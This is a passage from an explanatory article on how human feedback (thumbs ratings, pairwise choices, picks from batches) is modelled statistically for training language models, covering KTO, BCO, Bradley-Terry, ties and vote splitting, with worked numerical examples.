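Suppose 80,000 of 100,000 interactions satisfy the user. If 1 percent of satisfied users and 4 percent of dissatisfied users rate the response, the developer gets 800 thumbs up and 800 thumbs down. The approval rate is 50 percent, although 80 percent of the interactions satisfied the user.

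In the threshold model, selective clicking has exactly the same effect as a stricter rater. Here it divides the odds of a thumbs up by four, as would raising every threshold by log 4, or about 1.4. If the two click rates are the same everywhere, the differences between responses are still correct and only the absolute level is wrong. If the rates vary by prompt or by user, a worse response can again score higher. If the angriest users are the most likely to click, the size of the distortion also depends on the response.

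*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* proposes to correct the approval rate by topic. Suppose half of all interactions are about writing, where 90 percent go well, and half are about code, where 50 percent do. If 1 percent of writers and 3 percent of programmers rate the response, the raw approval rate is 60 percent. Weighting each topic's approval rate by its share of all interactions gives the true figure of 70 percent.

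This correction works only if, within a topic, a user's decision to click doesn't depend on how good the response was. If dissatisfied programmers click more often than satisfied ones, the corrected figure is still too low. The developer can't detect this from the thumbs alone and would have to survey a random sample of the users who didn't click.

### How KTO trains on unpaired thumbs

Companies including Meta and OpenAI (in its 2025 update to GPT-4o) have trained models on users' reactions. DPO can't use such data directly because it needs a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt, while a user usually rates only one. Ethayarajh and colleagues developed Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) for this case. KTO is named after the psychologists behind prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

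KTO repeats four steps during training:

1. For each labeled response y to a prompt x, it computes an implied reward, r = log(π(y|x) ÷ π_ref(y|x)). Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives the response, and π_ref is the probability under a fixed reference model, usually the version from before this training. The reward is positive if training has made the response more likely.
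2. It estimates a reference point, z₀. In theory, this is the average implied reward of everything the model might write in answer to the prompt. Generating enough responses to measure that is slow, so KTO takes a small batch of examples, matches each prompt with the response to another prompt, and averages the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs. If the average is negative, it uses zero.
3. It computes a value for each response, which is σ(β(r − z₀)) after a thumbs up and σ(β(z₀ − r)) after a thumbs down. The function σ is the logistic curve, and β controls how quickly the value levels off.
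4. It adjusts the model to increase the average value, with separate weights for thumbs up and thumbs down.

The reference point z₀ discourages crude solutions, because raising the probability of approved responses in a way that also raises z₀ barely reduces the loss. The logistic curve is flat at both ends, so responses with implied rewards far from z₀ have little effect on training. This can protect the model from mislabeled examples, but it can also stop it from learning difficult ones.

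z₀ acts as a threshold, but KTO doesn't estimate it from the raters' standards. Every example in a batch gets the same z₀, regardless of the rater or prompt. It also changes as the model changes, even though the raters gave their labels earlier, with other responses in mind.

The experiments show that a reference point helps training, but they don't show that this particular one matches people's thresholds. Removing the reference point lowered scores by 3.6 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and by 4.0 points on GSM8K, a set of math problems. But the training labels came from comparisons, where each preferred response counted as a thumbs up and each rejected one as a thumbs down, so a bad response could get a thumbs up because the other response was worse.

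In another experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues kept only one response per prompt, which cut the training data by 72 percent, though the labels again came from comparisons. The resulting KTO model beat reference answers 63.1 percent of the time, against 60.0 percent for DPO with all the data. The margins of error overlap, so the result is stronger evidence that KTO can work without pairs than that it beats DPO.

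KTO also discards most of the information in the overall approval rate. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights that give all the thumbs up together between 1 and 1.5 times the influence of all the thumbs down. With one thumbs up for every ten thumbs down, each thumbs up counts 10 to 15 times as much as each thumbs down. Under the threshold model, that many thumbs down would be evidence that most responses were below the threshold. Losing this evidence does little harm when the aim is finding the best response to each prompt. But a developer who wants to know when to withhold a response shouldn't treat KTO's implied rewards as levels of approval.

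### Binary classifier optimization

*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) presents a more direct method, BCO, which trains the chatbot as a classifier that predicts a thumbs up with probability σ(r − δ), where r is now the implied reward multiplied by β. This is the threshold model with the same threshold, δ, for everyone.

The justification for the method comes from its relation to DPO. For a preferred response with reward r₁ and a rejected one with reward r₂, DPO's loss is −log σ(r₁ − r₂). The classifier's loss is −log σ(r₁ − δ) − log σ(δ − r₂), which is always larger. Minimizing the classifier's loss therefore minimizes an upper bound on DPO's loss.

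δ determines how close that ceiling is to DPO's loss. If r₁ is 5 and r₂ is 3, DPO's loss is 0.13. With δ at 0, the classifier's loss is 3.06, almost all of it from the rejected response, whose reward is well above zero. With δ at 4, halfway between the two rewards, the loss falls to 0.63. BCO therefore sets δ midway between the average reward of responses with a thumbs up and the average reward of those with a thumbs down. This brings the method closer to DPO, but δ, like KTO's z₀, does not measure any rater's standard.

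The argument also depends on both kinds of label coming from the same mix of prompts. If a chatbot writes well but codes badly, most of the thumbs up will be for writing and most of the thumbs down for code. Training could then penalize responses for their topic rather than their quality. BCO uses a small classifier to estimate how likely each prompt is to get a thumbs up, then gives more weight to a thumbs down where that likelihood is high. This reduces the effect of some topics having stricter raters, but it doesn't correct for differences in strictness between raters on the same topic. It also gives up the comparison of quality across prompts that a shared threshold would allow.

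In one test, a model trained with a plain classifier beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses 12.2 percent of the time. This rose to 13.8 percent with the midpoint alone, 14.8 percent with the weights alone, and 16.2 percent with both. Jung and colleagues created the labels by counting a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs up and anything lower as a thumbs down. The test had a mismatch between prompts, as real data would, but it used the same cutoff for every label, so it can't show how well BCO works when raters have different thresholds.

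*MR-Align* (2025) adapts KTO to make reasoning models more factual. In *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that standard BCO averages the rewards of all the responses in a batch together, which pulls δ toward the more common label when one label is much more common than the other. If approved responses average 2 and rejected ones −2, the midpoint is 0, but a batch with nine rejected responses for each approved one averages −1.6. They instead keep a separate running average for each label and set δ to the midpoint of the two.

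Ma and colleagues also train a separate add-on to the model for each user, so users no longer have to share a reference point. Their method outperformed both KTO and BCO on personalized writing tasks. However, it treats a user's own past writing as thumbs up and other people's writing as a noisy form of thumbs down. The results therefore show that it can learn a person's style, but leave open whether it can learn how strict she is when giving a thumbs up or down.

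### Approval as a vote

In social choice theory, counting thumbs up is *approval voting*, in which voters approve of as many options as they like and the option with the most approvals wins. The political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematician Peter Fishburn analyzed it in a 1978 paper. They call a ballot sincere if, whenever the voter approves of an option, she also approves of every option she likes better.

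Thumbs up and down labels express a rater's whole preference when she sorts responses into only two classes, good and bad, and is indifferent within each class. She then has only one sincere way to label them. She also gains nothing by lying, because approving a bad response can only help it win, and rejecting a good one can only hurt its chances.

If raters only distinguish good responses from bad ones and approve the good ones, the response with the most approvals also wins a majority vote against any other response. Raters who approve both A and B, or neither, are indifferent between them. A's margin over B is the number of raters who approve only A minus the number who approve only B, which equals A's total approvals minus B's. The response with the most approvals also has the highest average utility if the gap between good and bad is the same size for every rater.

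When raters check whether a program runs or an answer gives the correct date, they may care about little except whether the response passes. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) argues that people often want some qualities, such as harmlessness, only to reach an acceptable level. In its experiment, GPT-4 judged more than 90 percent of the responses that a reward model scored above a cutoff to be harmless. But GPT-4 decided only whether each response was harmless, so the experiment couldn't show whether people care about differences above the cutoff.

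With three or more levels of quality, a rater can sincerely divide the responses into good and bad in several ways. In the earlier example of 100 raters, C won at one threshold and B at another. If the threshold were 6.5, each rater would approve of only her favorite, and A would win with 40 approvals. Any of the three responses can therefore win with sincere labels, depending only on where the raters draw the line.

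## Choosing the better of two responses

A rater who picks the better of two responses doesn't need a threshold for approval, because they only compare the responses with each other. A strict rater and a lenient one can therefore make the same choice, which removes the main problem with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. But the choice doesn't show whether both responses were good or both were bad.

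Most developers analyze these choices with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = exp(u_A) ÷ (exp(u_A) + exp(u_B)) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)))

### Two shapes of noise

The formula follows from a random utility model in which the noise on each response is independent and has a *Gumbel distribution*, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the high side. The derivation takes four steps:

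1. Write the noise on A as −log E_A, where E_A is a random waiting time with an exponential distribution and an average of 1. Gumbel noise always has this form.
2. The perceived utility of A is then u_A − log E_A, which equals −log(E_A × exp(−u_A)).
3. The rater picks the response with the higher perceived utility, so she picks the one with the smaller value of E × exp(−u). That value is also an exponential waiting time, like the wait for an alarm that goes off at an average rate of exp(u).
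4. When two such alarms race, the chance that A's goes off first is its rate divided by the sum of the two rates, which is the Bradley-Terry formula.

Thurstone used normal noise instead. If the noise on each response has standard deviation s, the difference between two independent noise terms has standard deviation s√2, so

P(A over B) = Φ((u_A − u_B) ÷ (s√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The two models are hard to tell apart except when one response is much better. Suppose we scale them to agree on the gap at which raters choose the better response 73 percent of the time. At five times that gap, the worse response wins about one comparison in 150 under Bradley-Terry and one in nearly 1,000 under Thurstone's model. A careless click against a much better response therefore moves Thurstone's estimates more.

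### The free constant and the borrowed unit

Both formulas use only the difference between utilities. Raters compare responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the utilities for each prompt wouldn't change the predicted choices. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether a chatbot is better at writing letters or code.

Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which response to a prompt is best, but it can greatly affect how long a system should keep going. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a robot that loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. If it gained 1 point per step instead, its best plan would be to avoid the goal forever. Yet a rater who compares clips of equal length by their total points would give the same labels in both cases.

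The unit of utility also depends on the noise. With noise of scale s, the Bradley-Terry formula depends on (u_A − u_B) ÷ s, so a gap of 1 means a 73 percent choice rate only because analysts set s to 1. Leaderboards often use another scale. *RSI Arena* (2026) uses the one from the website Arena.ai, formerly Chatbot Arena, where a gap of 100 points means a 64 percent win rate and a gap of about 174 points means 73 percent.

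Setting the noise level by convention doesn't work if the noise varies between prompts. Suppose one response has 2 more units of utility than another on both a math prompt and a poetry prompt, but the noise is four times as large for poetry. Raters would choose the better response 88 percent of the time in math and 62 percent in poetry. The fitted gaps would be 2 and 0.5, and a developer who averaged them would give math four times the weight of poetry, even though the true gaps are equal.

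### Why a trivial improvement can look vital

Whitfill and Slocum object that fixing a typo and correcting dangerous medical advice can raise a Bradley-Terry score by similar amounts. This happens because a choice rate measures the gap between two responses relative to the noise in the rater's comparison, and that noise is much smaller when the responses are nearly identical.

Thurstone's general law allows the noise in a rater's judgments of two responses to be correlated. Suppose two versions of a formal letter differ only by a typo. A rater in the mood for formality will like both versions more, so that part of the noise cancels when they are compared. If the noise on the two versions has a correlation of 0.99, the noise in their difference is a tenth of what it would be for unrelated responses. With a gap of 0.3 standard deviations, the rater would then choose the better version 98 percent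 of the time, the same rate as for a gap of 3 between unrelated responses. Bradley-Terry assumes independent noise, so it would infer the same gap for both pairs.

With no noise, both improvements win every time. Knox and colleagues prove that noiseless choices can leave the best decision undetermined, as in the earlier example of the bold and vague answers.

Votes on Chatbot Arena show the same pattern between whole models. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analyzed 1.8 million votes and found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley-Terry scores predict, and votes between models from the same lab were 1.12 times as decisive. They attribute this to voters judging near-copies on the few details that differ. Correcting for the effect barely changed the order of the leaderboard. It matters more to a lab comparing a new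 version with the old one, because a convincing win rate may reflect a small but consistent improvement.

### What a comparison dataset contains

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data rather than from a model. Each record in a dataset lists a prompt, the response that won and the response that lost. For every pair that raters compared, the records give a win rate:

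win rate of A over B = (records in which A beat B) ÷ (all records that compare A and B)

These win rates, which Pukdee and colleagues call the *conditional preference distribution*, are all the dataset encodes about preferences. How often each pair appears depends on how the developer collected the data. If a pair never appears, any prediction about it comes from the model.

The Bradley-Terry model can represent a set of win rates if and only if we can give every response a positive weight so that, for each compared pair, the odds that one beats the other equal the ratio of their weights. If A beats B by two to one and B beats C by three to one, then A must beat C by six to one, or about 86 percent of the time. If A beats C at any other rate, no set of weights fits all three pairs. Checking such triples is a standard test of the model.

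A developer can guarantee this condition by drawing the winner for each prompt from a good source and the loser, independently, from a bad one. The score of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the good source to its probability under the bad source. This method is convenient for synthetic data, but the scores measure resemblance to the good source rather than what any rater prefers.

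Pukdee and colleagues suggest treating strong dependence between winners and losers as a sign that Bradley-Terry may not fit, for instance if someone wrote each winner by editing the loser. But this is a weak sign, because a mediocre draft tends to win only against worse ones. Even raters who follow the model perfectly will therefore usually produce dependent winners and losers when they choose between random drafts.

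### What the fit recovers when the model is wrong

A computer can fit Bradley-Terry scores to any win rates. Pukdee and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, the fit is the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true win rates. The closest model has the smallest average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another, with each pair weighted by how often raters compared it.

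Even the closest model can rank responses in the wrong order. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) constructs a case with three responses, where A is truly the best and C the worst. The table shows one version, in which each pair is compared equally often.

| Pair | Actual win rate of the first | Win rate under the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 47% |
| A against C | 60% | 73% |
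| B against C | 88% | 75% |

The majority is correct for every pair, but the fitted Bradley-Terry model ranks B first. When all pairs are equally common, the model ranks responses by their average win rate, or Borda score. B beats C easily, which raises B's average to 64 percent, compared with 60 percent for A. The ranking depends partly on how often each pair is compared, and A would come first if the developer compared A with B ten times as often as the other pairs.

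More data doesn't remove this kind of error. In a simulation by Pukdee and colleagues, raising the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072 cut the average error in predicted win rates from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the Bradley-Terry model was correct, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points when it was wrong.

How well the model fits depends on the data. Xing examined 15,001 Arena votes between 32 language models and rejected every possible single set of scores at the 1 percent level. The misfit was small, though, at about 0.003 bits per vote. Those votes pool many prompts and people, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model fits responses to a single prompt.

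### Margin and connectivity

The number of comparisons a developer needs depends partly on each pair's *margin*, the gap between the true scores of its two responses. We order a pair correctly whenever the error in the estimated gap is smaller than the true gap, so we can order pairs with wider margins correctly from less accurate estimates.

*Connectivity* measures how well the comparisons determine the score differences that matter when the scores are used. In the simplest case, each response has its own score, and we can draw the responses as points and the comparisons as lines between them. If the points form two groups with no line between them, connectivity is zero, because we can't place the scores in one group relative to those in the other. If the points form a long chain, connectivity is low but not zero, because errors add up along the chain. A reward model also connects responses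 through their shared features. If the training pairs never differ in tone, for example, we can't learn from the labels how much tone matters.

Pukdee and colleagues combine the two in a lower bound on the share of pairs that the fitted scores put in the right order. When Bradley-Terry is true, that share is at least

(share of pairs with a margin of k or more) − C ÷ (k² × connectivity)

for any k above zero. C shrinks as comparisons accumulate and grows with the flexibility of the reward model. Halving the connectivity doubles the penalty, while halving the margin that we want to resolve quadruples it.

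To see whether this matters for real data, they trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. They tested all the models on prompts from one of those datasets, UltraFeedback, using another reward model to supply the correct answers.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
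| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP beat the two safety-focused datasets despite its smaller margins, which fits the theory. But the evidence is thin, because there are only four datasets, the winner had the advantage of matching the test prompts, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity. It is still sensible to choose pairs that resemble the comparisons the scores will be used for, and to avoid splitting the data into groups with no comparisons between them.

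### What a forced choice hides

Raters often don't pick a winner when they have other options. Of the Arena votes that *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyzes, 18.7 percent were ties and 17.0 percent were "both are bad". If raters had been forced to pick one response, these votes, more than a third of the total, would have been recorded as preferences.

Saravanan and colleagues work out exactly what this loses. Code a preference for A as +1, a preference for B as −1 and no preference as 0. Three numbers then describe a pair:

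- μ is the average answer across all raters.
- τ, the *persistent disagreement*, is the variance between raters' own average answers.
- α is the share of answers that express no preference.

If raters without a preference flip a fair coin, forced choices identify only μ. Any τ and α are possible as long as α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². A 50-50 split means μ is 0, which allows all three explanations given earlier.

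| Explanation of a 50-50 split | τ | α | A sensible reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater chooses at random | 0 | 0 | Average more labels |
| Two firm camps of equal size | 1 | 0 | Personalize |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | Ask a better question, or accept a tie |

Asking the same rater again identifies τ, because τ is twice the gap between how often two different raters disagree and how often one rater disagrees with herself. If different raters disagree 50 percent of the time and a rater disagrees with herself 10 percent of the time, τ is 2 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.8. Two equal camps with opposite favorites would produce these figures if their members chose their own favorite about 95 percent of the time. When τ is 0.8, α can't exceed 0.2. Adding an abstain button would measure α directly.

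Doing this for every pair would be impractical. Suppose a developer wants to choose the right reaction to one pair with 95 percent confidence, when τ and α are each 0.2 away from the cutoffs between reactions. The guarantee by Saravanan and colleagues requires about 15,300 ordinary labels, 3,800 repeated questions and 240 labels with an abstain option. These are worst-case numbers, and the paper's simulations used far fewer. But the formula for τ also holds for averages, so a developer can ask a few repeated questions about each of many pairs and learn how much of the disagreement in the whole dataset is persistent.

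Real raters may be much less consistent than in the example. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days. When they had first called a response "much better", they preferred it again 73.9 percent of the time. For "slightly better", the figure was 58.6 percent, based on only 29 judgments.

Letting raters declare a tie also changes how much they appear to disagree. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), pairs of human annotators compared research ideas. The two annotators gave the same answer 44 percent of the time and chose opposite winners 10 percent of the time. In the other 46 percent, one chose a winner and the other declared a tie. If they had been forced to choose, many of these cases would have looked like conflicts.

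Ties carry information if the model has a place for them. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) uses an extension of Bradley-Terry by the statistician Roger Davidson, in which

P(tie) = ν ÷ (exp(d ÷ 2) + exp(−d ÷ 2) + ν)

where d is the utility gap and ν measures how readily raters declare ties. With ν at 1, raters call a tie 33 percent of the time when the responses are equally good and 12 percent of the time when the gap is 4. A tie is therefore evidence that the gap is small.

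### Conflict within one rater

A rater can also hesitate because both responses have strong points. Suppose a user asks about a relative's illness, and one answer is more accurate while the other is kinder. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) model such a rater as having several priorities and add up the evidence for each response separately.

| Case | Evidence for A | Evidence for B | Difference | Total |
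|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate against kind | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Two nearly identical answers | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's model use only the difference, so they predict the same choice rate in both cases. In Flanigan and Si's model, the rater is *indifferent* if the total is too low and *conflicted* if the difference is too small a fraction of the total. The standard models are the special case in which the rater is never indifferent or conflicted and can judge a response on each priority without knowing how the system behaves elsewhere.

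People often seem torn when the stakes are high. Flanigan and Si coded interviews in which 20 people talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. They found signs of indecision in 18 people, 8 of whom showed them on at least two of the three choices. The signs they counted included hedging and self-correction, which are also part of ordinary speech, so the true share may be lower. Choices between chatbot responses are usually easier.

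They then simulated people who, when undecided, flipped a coin, followed their top priority or favored whichever option was more like them. A Bradley-Terry learner's estimates of how much each priority mattered were off by 14 to 24 percent of the largest possible error. Its decisions were still good on average, losing at most 2.6 percent of the available utility, but in the worst case they lost 17 to 39 percent.

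When the simulated people could report indecision, the error after 100 questions was 0.014, on a scale where the largest possible error is 2. The error was 0.16 for forced choices with ideal Bradley-Terry noise, and 0.34 when undecided answers were discarded. Letting people distinguish conflict from indifference made almost no difference, so one "can't decide" button may be enough. However, the simulation assumes that people use the button honestly, and real raters might press it to save effort.

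No button lets a rater express priorities about a chatbot's behavior as a whole. Suppose a rater wants half of a chatbot's stories to have heroines, but otherwise very slightly prefers heroes. She can't express the wish for balance when she is asked about one story at a time, so her choices reveal only the slight preference. A chatbot that follows them perfectly will write about heroes every time. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons within single prompts, however many, can't identify how much some priorities of this kind matter.

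### Differences that raters miss

An even split can also hide a large difference that few raters notice, such as a subtle bug in one of two programs. Xing models the log-odds of choosing A as

η + β × (u_A − u_B)

where the utilities are those the rater would arrive at after careful study, β is how much attention she gives the difference, and η is a default tendency, such as choosing the more confident answer. If η is 0, a trivial gap of 0.3 with full attention (β = 1) gives a 57 percent choice rate. So does a serious gap of 3 with a tenth of the attention. Xing calls these cases "hard because close" and "hard because hidden".

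Comparisons alone can't separate utilities from defaults, because for any utilities we propose, some set of defaults will reproduce the observed choice rates exactly. Uneven attention also explains why the fit put B first in the earlier example. The raters easily noticed the difference between B and C but paid little attention to A's advantages.

When the choice is close to even, the number of labels needed to learn which response is better grows roughly with 1 ÷ β², even if the rater's attention, β, is known. A tenth of the attention therefore requires about a hundred times as many labels. Giving raters more time, or tools such as a program that runs the code, may be cheaper than collecting more labels.

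Xing suggests also recording how long raters take. In an older experiment, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The choices carried almost no information about the size of the difference, but response times fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest gaps. People also differed sixfold in how sharply their choices responded to the same gap. These results show that a slow choice can indicate that two options are close, but not that timing can reveal a hidden difference, because nothing in the task was hidden. A rater who never notices a bug has no reason to slow down.

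### Order and visible features

If raters lean toward whichever response they see first, the log-odds of choosing A rise by a bonus b when A comes first and fall by b when A comes second. Showing each pair in both orders, or randomizing the order, keeps the better response ahead but pulls its win rate toward 50 percent. With a true gap of 1 and a bonus of 2, the average win rate is 61 percent instead of 73, and the analyst would estimate a gap of 0.45. *OSCAR* (2026) calculates that the estimate falls to 0.08 with a bonus of 4 for AI judges, which often favor one position. Recording the order and adding b to the model corrects the underestimate.

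It is less clear how large b is for people. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators gave stable answers when they saw the same pairs again in reverse order after a long delay. But they were rating how similar the responses in each pair were, and order may matter more when people have to choose the better one.

Length is more visibly associated with choices. Raters in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a set of human judgments in several languages, favored the longer response most often in Hindi, picking it 85.6 percent of the time when judging relevance. The longer responses may have been better, so this figure alone doesn't measure a bias toward length. *RSI Arena* likewise found that voters prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers.

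Arena.ai's usual remedy is *style control*, which has been its default since May 2025. Style control adds measures of length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that each model's score reflects how often it would win if the two answers had the same style.

Style control is both a statistical correction and a decision about what should count. If every response gets a fixed bonus for its style, Bradley-Terry fits the choices perfectly, with the bonus included in the score. Neither the fit nor further comparisons of the same kind can show whether raters like longer answers because the extra detail is useful or because length is easy to see. Style control removes both effects from the score. To tell them apart, a developer could pad a response without adding content and see whether raters like it more.

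## Picking the best response from a batch

Image generators often show several candidates at once and let the user choose. On the Stable Foundation Discord server, users typed a description and a bot replied with images, usually four. A user could send one image back to get refined versions of it. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, collected 25,205 of these choices from 2,659 users, covering 98,807 images. They treated each chosen image as preferred and the rest of its batch as not preferred. They then used the choices to fine-tune CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text.

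The fine-tuned model correctly predicted 43.5 percent of new picks, compared with 26.1 percent for random guessing. People predicting which image someone else would choose were right only 42.0 percent of the time. The picked images are labeled "preferred", but users chose an image in order to refine it, so some may have picked the most promising draft rather than the best finished picture. Users who disliked all four could type a new prompt instead, which left no pick in the dataset.

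Developers collect picks for text too. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta in which 3,603 annotators in five countries chose the best of four chatbot responses.

### From Luce's axiom to the multinomial logit

The usual model of a pick follows from Luce's *choice axiom*. Suppose S is a smaller batch taken from a larger batch T. The axiom holds that

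P(A from T) = P(the pick from T is in S) × P(A from S)

For example, if two of four drafts are formal, the chance of picking formal draft A is the chance of picking either formal draft, times the chance of picking A if only the formal drafts were available. The model follows in four steps:

1. Let T contain every response, and let the weight w_A be the chance of picking A from T. Assume that every weight is above zero.
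2. The chance that the pick from T is in S is the sum of the weights in S.
3. Rearranging the axiom gives P(A from S) = w_A ÷ (sum of the weights in S).
4. Writing each weight as exp(u) gives P(A from S) = exp(u_A) ÷ (sum of exp(u) over the responses in S).

In the *multinomial logit* model, a rater picks each response with probability proportional to the exponential of its utility. With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Adding independent Gumbel noise to each utility and picking the highest total leads to the same formula, because the argument for two responses extends to any number. If four responses have utilities 3, 2, 1 and 0, raters pick them 64, 24, 9 and 3 percent of the time.

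Dividing the formula for A by the formula for B cancels the sum, so the odds of A over B are exp(u_A − u_B) whatever else is in the batch, a property called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. In the example, the odds are 2.7 to 1 whether a rater sees the full batch or only A and B. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, note that the logit is the only random utility model with this property. If the property holds, enough picks from a single batch identify all the utility differences between its responses, and those differences predict the picks from any smaller batch drawn from it.

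*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) uses the logit to train chatbots directly on picks. The method computes the logit chance of the rater's pick from DPO's implied reward for each response, then adjusts the chatbot to raise that chance. With two responses, this is ordinary DPO.

Tang and Feng also derive a version from a model that uses only the order of the responses. In that model, a response's chance of winning falls by the same factor for each response ranked above it in the batch. Adding a response then changes the odds between A and B only if it ranks between them, but that is enough to violate independence. They report strong results with this version, which suggests that good training doesn't depend on the logit being right.

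### What a pick leaves out

When a rater picks the best of four responses, the pick gives three of the six possible pairwise comparisons, because it shows that the rater prefers the winner to each of the others. It doesn't show how the rater would rank the other three. Like a paired comparison, it also doesn't show whether the rater thought the winner was good, unless raters can reject the whole batch, as Rho and Lee's annotators could.

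With many picks, the logit ranks the responses a rater passed over by how often each is picked overall. This ranking can be badly wrong, as in the earlier example of 100 raters, where A got 40 picks, C got 35 and B got 25. The table compares the win rates the logit infers from those picks with the rates found by asking the same raters about each pair.

| Pair | Inferred from picks | Asked directly |
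|---|---|---|
| A over B | 62% | 40% |
| A over C | 53% | 40% |
| C over B | 58% | 35% |

The logit gets all three majorities wrong. For instance, A's 40 supporters all rank B above C, but their picks record only that they like A best.

This matters to anyone who inherits a dataset of comparisons because, as Tang and Feng note, developers typically reduce richer feedback to pairs. One way is to record the winner of a batch as beating each loser. If independence of irrelevant alternatives holds, these pairs have the same win rates as direct comparisons. If it doesn't, they can have win rates like those in the middle column, and nobody could tell the difference from the records, so it is important to find out how many responses the raters saw at once.

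*Efficient and Accurate Top-K Recovery from Choice Data* (Nguyen, 2022) proves that fitting a logit model picks out the same top responses as counting wins, given unlimited picks from random batches of one size. This holds even if the model is wrong about how raters choose.

Nguyen also finds that larger batches bring diminishing returns. Under the logit, the number of picks needed to find the best responses in a large pool is roughly proportional to 1 + 1/m, where m is the batch size. If that were exact, batches of four would need a sixth fewer picks than pairs, but raters would have to read two-thirds more responses in total.

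### When a near-copy splits the vote

Suppose the developer adds A′, a copy of A with a few words changed, and A's 40 supporters split evenly between the two. To predict the result from the original picks, Luce's model gives A′ the same weight as A, so the weights are 40, 40, 35 and 25, for a total of 140.

| Response | Actual picks | Luce's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 29% |
| A′ | 20% | 29% |
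| C | 35% | 25% |
| B | 25% | 18% |

C now wins, although nobody's opinion of A, B or C has changed. The model predicted that A and A′ would together get 57 percent of the picks, as if adding a duplicate would win new supporters. If the developer refits the logit to the new picks, A drops from 0.13 units above C to 0.56 units below it.

Thumbs ratings don't have this problem, because a rater can approve of both A and A′. Adding A′ also doesn't change paired comparisons of A with B and C, though near-copies can still distort a reward model trained on pairs.

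The economist Gerard Debreu raised this objection to Luce's axiom in 1960. Transport researchers know it as the red bus/blue bus problem. If half of commuters drive and half take a red bus, adding an identical blue bus should leave half driving, but the logit model predicts that only a third will drive.

In 1972, the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed an alternative called *elimination by aspects*, in which people repeatedly choose a feature and discard the options that lack it. A copy of an option has the same features as the original, so it takes half of the original's share of choices and nothing from the other options.

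Real choices may follow neither rule. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested a commercial AI system that assigns a probability to each option in a list. When they added a paraphrase of a wrong answer, the right answer's average probability fell only from 65.6 to 64.0 percent, while Luce's model predicted a fall to about 49 percent. But the paraphrase got only about a third of the two versions' combined probability, rather than half. A developer who uses AI judges can't assume that near-copies split the vote evenly, and the same may be true of human raters.

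Near-copies are likely when one chatbot writes the whole batch. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four responses to everyday prompts from 21 language models. On average, only 15 percent of the sets included a response that reflected traditional rather than secular values. Asking a model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised the share to 60 percent. In tests with an AI judge standing in for raters, fine-tuning on ordinary batches barely taught models the judge's values. Models fine-tuned on the varied batches beat the originals about 70 to 90 percent of the time.

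Community Alignment therefore uses deliberately varied batches. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators saw three varied responses and one default response from Meta's Llama model. This makes it easier to learn what different people like, but each response's share of picks still depends on the other responses in the batch. A default response that often wins against these three might do worse in a batch with other default responses, because they would split the vote.

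### What batches reveal that pairs can't

Vote splitting also shows which responses appeal to the same people. Suppose A, A′ and C have the same average utility. In one case, the three utilities vary independently and have the same distribution. In another, the utilities of A and A′ rise and fall together because raters who like one also like the other.

| Case | Every pair | Picks of A, A′ and C |
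|---|---|---|
| All three independent | 50-50 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| A and A′ move together | 50-50 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 |

In the second case, C either beats both others or loses to both, each half the time. When C loses, A and A′ share the wins. The paired comparisons are identical in the two cases, so no number of them could distinguish the cases.

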